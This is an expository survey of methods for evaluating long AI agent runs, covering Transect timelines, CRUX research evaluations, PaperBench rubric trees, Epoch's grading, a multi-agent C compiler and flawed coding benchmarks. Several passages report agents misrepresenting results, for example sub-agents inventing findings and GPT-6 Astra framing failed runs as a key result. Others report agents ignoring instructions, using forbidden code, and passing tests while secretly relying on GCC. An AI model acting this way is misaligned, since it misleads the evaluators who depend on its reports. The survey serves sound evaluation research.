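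where λ sets the overall strength of the penalties. Step 4 receives two-thirds of the total and step 11 one-third. A cap keeps the total below the difference in reward between success and failure, so a clumsy success still counts for more than a tidy failure. The agent gets no direct reward for reporting fewer errors, which removes an obvious incentive to hide them.

In ALFWorld, 95% of the groups of attempts provided a usable training signal with FAULT, compared with 41% with GRPO. A four-billion-parameter model completed 91.0% of the test tasks after training with FAULT, compared with 49.3% after training with GRPO. But over half of this difference came from first teaching the model to write diagnoses, using examples from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, since GRPO reached 71.6% when it started from the same preparation. On short question-answering tasks, FAULT scored 43.8%, slightly below the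 45.7% for GRPO with that preparation.

Zhu and colleagues found larger gains on tasks with more steps, but even their ALFWorld tests allowed at most 30 steps. The agent also has to read its whole run to diagnose it. It would have to diagnose a run of three million tokens in separate parts, and would miss the same kinds of problems as any judge that reads in chunks.

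## Following a 13-million-token research project

DynSTEER and STITCH score each part of a run, but someone trying to understand why a research project went wrong may first need a reliable account of what the agent was doing at each point. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds such an account from a transcript and leaves the judgment to a person. The UK AI Security Institute published it in October 2026 with an example run of about 13 million tokens (about 32,500 pages), in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper.

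### The assignment and the verdict

The run comes from a project called CRUX. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and asked them to write their own paper answering it. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

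In the Transect example, the question was about prior-fitted networks, models that classify the rows of a table using examples supplied with the request. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a change in the data lowers accuracy, but not when the change is harmless. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data.

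Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on this question and on one about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and rented GPUs. The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on prior-fitted networks received a 1 and the one on personality traits a 2.

The agents completed the engineering with almost no human help, but their conclusions were weak. In the first paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen thought the alarm largely copied published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where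 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. But the agents' reviewing model, which saw only the finished paper, also never recommended acceptance. This only weakly supports the reviewers' judgment, because nobody tested whether the model would accept a good paper.

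Reading the papers was enough to reject them, but explaining the failures required the transcripts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs. The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of their API budgets unspent and ignored instructions, including the page limit. In five cases, a sub-agent invented or misrepresented a result and the main agent caught the error before it reached the final draft, so a reviewer with only the finished paper could not have known about it.

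A rerun of the first question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same problems, although this agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are too few to show how well agents do research in general, and newer models may do better.

It is also unclear whether Nguyen reviewed the manuscript from the Transect example or one from another attempt at the same assignment. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 that cited 36 references, while Pilditch and colleagues describe one running Claude Opus 4.7 that cited 46. Neither paper explains the differences.

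### From transcript to timeline

In the Transect run, a main agent called the orchestrator planned the work and delegated much of it. It made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times. The software compacted the orchestrator's context eight times, and a human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly to help with practical problems such as permissions. Sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, so an evaluator who read everything the orchestrator wrote would still miss most of the record.

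Transect numbers the orchestrator's outputs and aligns everything else with them. It uses two kinds of scanner, which are programs that search the transcript for something particular. A structural scanner extracts facts already in the log, such as the time of a compaction, without using a language model. A judged scanner has a model choose a label from a fixed list. The evaluator writes and defines the labels before the analysis and can reuse them for similar runs.

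The timeline for this run has six layers:

| Layer | How Transect obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context size and compactions | From the log | Missing if the log is incomplete |
| Operator messages | From the log | Missing if the log is incomplete |
| Sub-agent launches | Times from the log, type of work from a model | The type reflects what the orchestrator asked for, not what the sub-agent did |
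| New references | A program searches for paper identifiers and titles | It can miss or mismatch titles |
| Research activity | A model picks one of ten labels, such as "Debugging", or "Other" | An output that does two things gets one label |
| Task-specific activity | A model picks one of 13 labels, such as "Benchmark construction", or "Other" | An output that does two things gets one label |

The horizontal axis shows the order of outputs, not time, so an output that took an hour is as wide as one that took a second. Each label links to the outputs it describes, so a reviewer who sees a change of activity next to a compaction can read that part of the transcript.

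This is decomposed evaluation, but unlike in summaries of summaries, a program combines the parts. It counts and arranges the labels, so no higher-level model can drop one because it seems unimportant. However, a label holds much less information than a summary. For example, the label "debugging" doesn't indicate what was broken or whether the agent fixed it.

### Five passes over 580 outputs

The orchestrator produced 580 outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each one five times with each of the two lists, making 5,800 judgments. For each judgment, it read the output's full text and tool arguments, along with up to three outputs on either side. Transect kept the most common label and merged neighboring outputs with the same label. With the task-specific list, this divided the run into 129 phases.

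The neighboring outputs help when, for example, a command's purpose is clear only from the message before it, but not when the explanation is hundreds of outputs away, like the customer's instruction in the billing job.

All five passes agreed on the research activity for 474 outputs (81.7%) and on the task-specific activity for 476 (82.1%). For the rest, a gray strip under the timeline shows how many of the ten possible pairs of passes disagreed. Four pairs disagree when one pass chooses a different label from the other four, and six disagree when the passes split three to two. The labels "Reflecting" and "Evidence interpretation" were comparatively unstable, probably because the two activities are hard to tell apart.

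High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. A model that labeled everything "Other" would agree with itself every time. All five passes came from one model reading the same text and definitions, so if it misunderstood a category in one pass, it probably did so in the others. If the passes had instead made independent mistakes, each 20% of the time, all five would be wrong together only 0.03% of the time. The same model had also done the research, and it may have been too ready to accept the agent's description of its own work.

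Transect warns users when average agreement between repeated passes falls below 80% or exceeds 95%. Agreement can be very high because the model relies on category names and ignores their definitions. To test for this, a user can replace the names with neutral codes and run the analysis again. Using several models makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

To find out whether the labels are correct, an evaluator has to compare them with something outside the model, usually labels from human experts. Transect is built on Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which supports such comparisons. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a guide for evaluators that includes repeatedly testing and revising a scanner. Pilditch and colleagues reported no expert labels for this run, so the labels' error rates are unknown.

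### Where the effort went

According to the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and tools with the operator's help. It did much of its early reading of the literature after that. In the middle of the run, it switched between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to disprove its own claims. Toward the end, it alternated between writing the paper and reviewing it.

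Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting" and 27 for "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the orchestrator was planning theoretical results for an alarm it had already proposed, and it gave the work to a sub-agent.

The agent may have spent little effort on new ideas, or the labels may have missed them. When the agent suggests an idea and starts testing it in the same output, that output gets only one label, and the labels don't cover what sub-agents wrote. In the run that Kirgis and colleagues analyzed, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. If the Transect run went similarly, two outputs seem too few to account for all the ideas.

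A person could check this by reading a random sample of the other 578 outputs. But even if a sample of 100 contained no hypotheses, up to about 15 of the 578 could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

Transect also counts the tokens that went into each activity, including the work of sub-agents launched during it:

| Activity | New-work tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million | 54% |
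| Writing the paper | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.15% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

The total is 14.5 million tokens, although the paper also reports that the run generated 13 million. Pilditch and colleagues don't define the 13 million figure, so it's unclear why the two figures differ. "New work" includes text the models read as well as text they wrote. It is the sum of the input, the output and the text newly stored in the provider's cache, with the cached part capped at the growth in context since the previous turn. Suppose an agent with 50,000 tokens of context receives a 3,000-token test log and writes a 500-token reply. If the cache has expired, the provider may have to store all 53,000 tokens again, but Transect counts only 3,500 as new work.

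This way of counting gives reviewing an especially high token count. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context, so everything it reads at first counts as new. If ten reviewers each read the same 20,000-token draft, that adds 200,000 tokens. A new idea, by contrast, may take only a few sentences. So although the agent used a large share of its tokens on the manuscript, the table doesn't show that it put 350 times as much thought into reviewing as into finding a solution.

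Even with that caution, the emphasis on the manuscript fits Kirgis and colleagues' runs, in which agents produced very thorough negative findings and few new ideas. The tools and instructions may also have encouraged this emphasis. Evaluators could test this by requiring the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing, then checking whether the distribution of work changes.

Operator messages and compactions might also have changed what the agent was doing. A new phase began within three tool calls after 18 of the 57 operator messages, and within ten after 28. But the run had 129 phases, and if they had started at random points, a new one would have followed about half of the messages within three calls and more than 90% within ten. Many of the messages arrived during long stretches of practical work, so the counts are not evidence that messages triggered changes. A new phase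 followed three of the eight compactions within three calls and four within ten, which is also below what chance would produce.

### References and shared files

Some of the most useful results didn't depend on a model's judgment. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references of the agent's paper and the human paper in three public registries, OpenAlex, Crossref and arXiv.

| | Agent's paper | Human paper |
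|---|---|---|
| Found in at least one registry | 20 | 60 |
| Matching title only | 8 | 5 |
| Unconfirmed | 18 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 69 |

The check could not confirm 39% of the agent's references, compared with 6% of the human authors'. An unconfirmed reference may be real but missing from a registry or cited with a mistake. Still, a reviewer would have much more to check in the agent's paper. Sub-agents assigned to citations used about five million tokens, or more than 100,000 for each reference in the final paper. The two papers had only 13 references in common, so the agent may also have missed much of the relevant literature.

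Another structural scanner traced how the agents worked together through shared files. It found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, two-thirds of them involving the folder containing the paper. In one case, a sub-agent was told to fix five major and four minor presentation problems, and the log shows that it opened the review describing them. A reviewer would still have to read its later edits to see whether it fixed the problems.

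The scanners had much more trouble working out why an agent opened a file. Fixed rules identified a purpose in 150 cases and a model did so in 214, leaving 558 unclear. The model's five passes agreed 77.6% of the time on its 214 cases, which is similar to the agreement on activities but covers less than a quarter of the file accesses. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many cases received a label as well as how consistent the labels were.

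### Compiled records against raw transcripts

Pilditch and colleagues didn't measure whether the timeline saves reviewers time or helps them find more problems. The closest evidence comes from *Parsing the Stream*, in which Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested a similar record with language models in place of human reviewers. Their program reads an agent's log as it grows and keeps an up-to-date page of facts such as the goal, the files touched, the tools used and recent errors.

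They compiled such records for 12 of their own agent sessions, with a median length of about six million tokens, and asked models questions such as which tool the agent used most. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.479 with the raw transcripts and 0.871 with the compiled records. It read 779,000 tokens in total with the transcripts and 57,000 with the records. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.850 with the records, well above Sonnet's score with the raw transcripts.

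But "raw" here means only the last 100,000 characters of each transcript, about 1% of a typical session. The model did fairly well on recent events, scoring 0.833 when asked for the user's latest request. When asked which files the agent had touched during the whole session, it scored 0.126, compared with 1.0 using the compiled record. The difference shows the value of covering the whole run, not that a model reads compiled text better than raw text.

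In a second, more informative comparison, Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave Sonnet a plain, shortened log of the whole session, up to the same limit of 100,000 characters. Sonnet received about eight times as many tokens as with the compiled record but scored 0.25 lower. Organizing the information therefore seems to help, at least when it is done with the questions in mind.

In this test it was, because the questions asked about facts that the page displays by name. A simple program could have answered nearly all of them correctly without a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test an agentic judge, which could have searched the full transcript and counted the tool calls with a line of code. Their compiled records also leave out what sub-agents did. In the Transect run, that would omit 89% of the tokens.

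Another of their experiments examined problems that build up over a long run. An agent had to open 120 files in sequence, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and report the sum of the numbers. With its full history in context, it succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts, although the history was only about 33,000 tokens long. When a program kept a running total and showed it to the agent, it succeeded in all 30. It also succeeded in all 30 when it had the full history and was told to keep notes at each step, and this method cost less.

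The program's total stopped being useful when the task changed to adding and subtracting the numbers alternately. At 60 files, the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with the compiled record and 6 of 10 with the full history. At 120 files, both methods failed every time, but an agent that kept its own notes succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. That agent could adapt its notes to the new task, while the program could only keep the kind of total its designers had built into it.

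An evaluator of the billing job could use either method to catch an agent that gradually loosens hundreds of tests. A program could count changes to the test files, and its count would be easy to verify. A judge that reads the run in order and keeps a list of loosened tests could also include those the agent loosened by editing other files, but someone would have to check the list against the transcript.

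## Grading a research result with a tree of criteria

An evaluator can also ignore the record of the run and grade the finished work in parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, does this for research. An agent receives a published machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its experiments, writing all the code from scratch. A judge checks the submission against hundreds of small requirements. As with comparing invoices in the billing job, a longer run doesn't require more grading.

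### Turning a paper into requirements

The benchmark uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each paper, the OpenAI team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric, a set of grading criteria. They started with a single requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. They split this into individual contributions, and then into specific outcomes such as training a certain model with certain settings. They stopped splitting when an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes.

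The result is a tree whose leaves are the requirements at the ends of its branches. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. If each leaf took 15 minutes to check, a person would need 104 hours to check one submission. In early trials, experts took tens of hours.

The agent has to submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. Once the agent has finished, the evaluators run this script on a fresh machine. They can then tell results that the code produces from numbers the agent simply typed in. There are three types of leaf:

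| Type of leaf | What it requires | Main evidence for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The code appears to implement something correctly | Source code and script |
| Execution | The script ran a particular experiment | Source code, script and log of the fresh run |
| Result Match | The output shows a particular finding from the paper | Script, log and files from the fresh run |

Matching every result would be enough to replicate a paper. Starace and colleagues added the other two types of criteria so that an agent gets partial credit for working code or a completed experiment even when its results don't match the paper's.

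### From leaves to a score

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. A program then works up the tree, giving each parent the weighted average of its children's scores:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The rubric's writers weight each requirement by hand according to its importance relative to the others under the same parent, regardless of difficulty. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score.

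Suppose a paper presents a new alarm for harmful changes in data, and its main claim is that the new alarm beats the existing one on real data. A small tree for it might have three branches:

| Branch and weight | Leaves, with weights and verdicts | Branch score |
|---|---|---|
| Code (3) | New alarm (2): pass. Existing alarm (1): pass. Method for setting the alarms' thresholds (1): fail | 3/4 = 0.75 |
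| Experiments (3) | Both alarms run on artificial changes (1): pass. Both run on real changes (1): pass | 2/2 = 1 |
| Results (4) | New alarm wins on artificial changes (1): pass. New alarm wins on real changes (3): fail | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The replication score is

(3 × 0.75 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.625,

or 62.5%. If the agent adds the missing method for setting thresholds and nothing else changes, the code branch scores 1 and the total rises to 70%. Six of the seven leaves now pass, but the one that fails is the paper's main claim. That leaf already has by far the largest share of the total, 30%. An evaluator who cares mainly about the conclusion should report that leaf separately or make passing it a condition of success.

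PaperBench provides some evidence that scores on the lower requirements are a poor guide to the results. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in the code score account for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Even that 23% overstates the connection, because the code leaves also count toward the full score.

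An agent can do good work and still fail a result leaf. The rubric is based on the assumption that the paper's findings are correct, so an agent that carefully reran an experiment and found that the original result did not hold would lose points.

### How accurate the judge was

The judging model grades each leaf in a separate request, which includes the paper, the whole rubric and the leaf's requirement. The submitted code is often too long to fit too, so the model first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Like the judges that choose which screenshots to open, it can miss important evidence. For example, if the agent's program accidentally trains on the test data and the mistake is in a file that ranks eleventh, every leaf about accuracy could pass.

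To test the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their verdict on each leaf with the judge's. F1 combines precision and recall, as in AJ-Bench.

| Judging model | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
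| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at a twelfth of the cost. It still got about one leaf in six wrong, and averaging over hundreds of leaves doesn't necessarily cancel such errors. Suppose a judge gets 17% of the verdicts wrong both on leaves that should pass and on leaves that should fail, and all leaves count equally. A submission that truly meets 20% of the requirements would then score

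0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.30,

and one that truly meets 90% would score about 0.76. Good and bad submissions would look more alike than they are. The actual judge must have passed bad work less often than this, at least on the weakest submissions, because agents running o3-mini averaged only 2.6%.

The tree makes each question small, but it doesn't reduce the total amount the judge reads. The judge used about 50 million input tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 per leaf, because it received the paper and the rubric again with each request. The total is more than 16 times the length of the billing agent's whole trajectory. But each request fits in a context window and covers only one criterion, and a person can check any verdict in a few minutes.

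The rubric also can't show how the agent got its results. Agents could browse the web but not use the original authors' code, and copied code might still satisfy a leaf. The team therefore searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and reviewed the matches by hand. It found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set their scores to zero.

### What partial credit revealed in 2025

In the main 2025 tests, the best agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2% with the same simple setup. These models are long out of date, so the scores are little guide to what agents can do now. They do show why partial credit is useful, because all the agents would probably have scored zero if they had been judged only on whether they replicated a whole paper.

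Partial credit also let the team track progress over time. The team recruited eight people who had or were working toward a PhD in machine learning, and graded their work and an o1 agent's work at intervals. The agent, which ran for 36 hours, was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

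### Experts and a known answer

Writing the rubrics took longer than any other part of the project. Each took several weeks from the first reading to the author's approval, including several full days of an expert's work. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics. This much work is practical for a benchmark that many developers will use for years, but rarely for a single project.

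The method also needs a finished paper to break into criteria. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) relaxes this requirement slightly by having agents test published claims from the social and behavioral sciences without giving them the new data they need. It divides 39 replications into three stages with 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit, about 80 per replication. The evaluator still knows in advance which claim the agent has to test.

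In open research, nobody knows in advance what the agent should find. If someone had written a tree for the unpublished human paper on prior-fitted networks and used it to grade the agent's paper on the same question, an agent that invented a better alarm of a different kind would have failed every leaf about the human authors' design.

One way to avoid this is to measure only the outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents could use any approach, but had to discover a training technique that would improve models as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A test like this needs no rubric, but it works only when a single number can measure the research goal.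 It also gives no credit for a good idea that fails because of a bug.

### Grading by the standard for employees

Much research has neither a known answer nor a single number to improve. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own everyday work and had the results graded by the standard it applies to its staff. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

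Epoch also used rubrics but interpreted the scores more strictly than PaperBench did. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They considered this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Only a score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task.

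Other evaluators use a lower passing threshold. *FrontierScience* (2026) grades answers to research questions with a flat list of criteria worth ten points in total and counts seven points as a success. The imaginary replication that scored 70% without confirming its paper's main claim would pass under this rule but fail under Epoch's.

Epoch's rule is very demanding when a task has many criteria. If a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 65% per criterion, it will do so in about 1%. The strict rule makes sense if a person has to find and fix each mistake before using the work, but it can hide a lot of progress. An average can also hide weaknesses, because a model may collect most of its points on the easier criteria. In Epoch's tasks, models often suggested promising research directions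 but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

One of the failures resembled the imaginary replication. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its work would have met rubric criteria for running the experiment, recording the scores and writing up a finding, but a grader who asked why so many runs had no answer would have rejected the conclusion.

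Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met a contractor's standard for analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

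These are small studies of work at one organization, so they can't show how models would do in other jobs. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each in the first round, a gap of a few points between models could easily be chance. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results suggests that human graders noticed differences that didn't show up in the benchmark results.

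Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace the human graders with a model. This preference is much more likely to bias a judge deciding whether a finding is important than one checking whether a script ran.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, raises a similar doubt. It included the task in which METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and another in which models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In September, METR (2026) had already reported using a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring an argument is the kind of work a judge does, and the difficulty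 here has nothing to do with length.

### Rubrics for open-ended research

If models could write good rubrics, evaluators could use rubrics for single projects as well as for benchmarks. *PaperGym* (2026) has a model write criteria for the originality of a research plan's method and the design of its experiments. The model bases some criteria on the research question alone and others on the question and a reference answer. When two other models applied such criteria, they gave the same pass or fail verdict nearly 80% of the time. That figure doesn't measure agreement with experts, and much of it may be due to chance, since two models that each passed 80% of the criteria at random would agree 68% of the time.

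*FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with expert ones in financial research by using both to score the same eight answers to each question. On two of three benchmarks, its rubrics produced rankings and scores closer to the experts' than those of any other automatic method. On the third, another method came closer, but the difference could be due to chance.

The other methods' rubrics usually named the right criteria but left out the correct values. For example, a criterion might require the answer to give a company's profit margin without specifying that the margin is 12%. A judge using it would pass an answer of 20% unless it looked up the figure. Someone has to know the correct value to include it in the criterion, and in open research that value is missing.

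*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points to the same difficulty. In the comparisons it covers, rubrics that models wrote without seeing a reference solution were worse than those written by experts. In essay scoring, however, rubrics refined on essays that people had already graded did as well as detailed human ones. The review recommends testing three things separately: whether the rubric measures the right skill, whether the judge applies it correctly, and whether the final grades improve when a human examiner uses the system. PaperBench compares its judge with human graders on each leaf, which tests only the second. For the first, it relies on the papers' authors having approved the rubrics.

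A generated rubric can also look better than it is when its scores are compared with an expert rubric's on ordinary answers. A strong answer tends to do well under almost any sensible rubric, so two rubrics can give similar scores while rewarding different things. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edits answers to satisfy or violate one of the rubrics, then scores them with both. If an edit raises an answer's score a lot under the generated rubric but not at all under the expert one, an agent trained on the generated rubric could learn to earn points without improving its answers.

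*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on unsolved scientific problems, provides the clearest evidence on where rubrics stop working in open research. Scientists specified a direction for follow-up work, and the team completed the rubrics before the scientists had seen any AI-written papers. The scientists then read the papers and gave their own verdicts. The rubric-based verdict on whether a paper had followed the direction matched the scientist's in all 41 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 91%, which would still be good enough for many purposes.

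Agreement fell to about 69% on scientific quality and impact, with a wide margin of error. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or guide the reader through its findings, a fault no rubric item could capture well. The researchers recommend using rubrics to check the necessary conditions that a scientist sets and having expert reviewers judge scientific merit.

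## Large software changes: tests, reviewers and proofs

Software is in one respect easier to grade than a research paper, because an evaluator can run it. If the tests are good enough, it should not matter how the agent arrived at the code. One well-documented attempt to work this way is the C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions, that a team of Claude agents built at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, described it in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

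### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced a 100,000-line compiler, written in Rust, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. They used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The output alone, not counting the results of the agents' commands, is about 350,000 pages, enough to fill a million-token context window 140 times.

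A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each session began without memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress in shared files. No agent directed the others. To claim a task, an agent named it in a small file added to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another.

The agents used the tests to decide what to do next. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, because he expected agents to solve the wrong problem if a test was faulty. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

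This arrangement broke down with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one large task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler, GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the test could switch some of the remaining files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled a particular pair of files, and these needed a separate search.

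The tests checked the finished work in parts instead of the record of how it was made, so no model had to read 2,000 sessions to find a faulty file. But the method requires a trusted program that already does the same job, such as the billing company's old program. A company building something new can't use it.

Carlini also designed the tests around the agents' limited context. The tests printed only a few lines and sent the details to a log that the agents could search. A fast option ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same every time so that the agent would notice if it broke something. If the samples were independent, sixteen samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

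### Defects behind a 99% pass rate

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It built a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it could compile and run the game Doom. It also had serious defects, several of which ordinary tests would miss:

| Known defect | Why a test could still pass |
|---|---|
| It calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors | Linux starts, whichever compiler did the work |
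| With every optimization on, its programs are less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off | The programs give the right output |
| It cannot build some real projects | The projects may need features that the suites don't cover |
| Its source code is well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer | The tests run the compiler without examining its source |

The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were also still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. An evaluator could discover the dependence on GCC by removing GCC from the test machine, but would first have to suspect it.

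Test suites can be misleading on their own. In an earlier attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini improved the tests by watching for the agents' mistakes and writing a new test for each kind. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he set up automatic checks on every change. To do this, he needed to know something about how the runs were going wrong, but he did not have to read the whole record.

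Judging the design required someone to read the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarized a review by Chris Lattner, whose work includes the Clang compiler. Lattner was generally impressed, and thought that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation. The code's length also makes it hard for a model to review. At ten tokens a line, the compiler's source would be about a million tokens, enough to fill the largest context windows and leave no room for instructions.

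### When the tests themselves are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark for coding agents, with 500 problems from open-source projects. A solution must pass tests that the original code failed and tests that check whether existing features still work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

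At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that enforced a detail missing from the task. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

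OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The models could reproduce certain fixes, or details of the problem descriptions, word for word. A model that has seen a solution can meet a hidden requirement that it could not have worked out, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Denying agents internet access, as Carlini did, doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

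OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. A review that relied mainly on AI agents identified this problem in only 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice than strict ones because people tend to investigate failures. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed many lenient tests.

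### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether the people who maintain a project would merge an agent's change into it. Its grading method, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, combines tests with judgments by a model:

| Question | How the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It runs its own tests. For some open-ended tasks, a model first adapts them to details such as the agent's function names |
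| Does the change damage the project or break its formatting rules? | It runs the project's build and style checks |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the original problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the change stay within the task? | It checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help |
| Is the code well written? | A model reads the change and scores it against a written criterion |

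Running the agent's tests on the old code catches those that would pass whether or not the agent fixed anything. Failing on the old code is only a minimum standard, since a test that calls a newly added function will fail there even if it checks nothing useful.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. This avoids a weakness of rubric trees, where work can earn many points despite failing an essential requirement.

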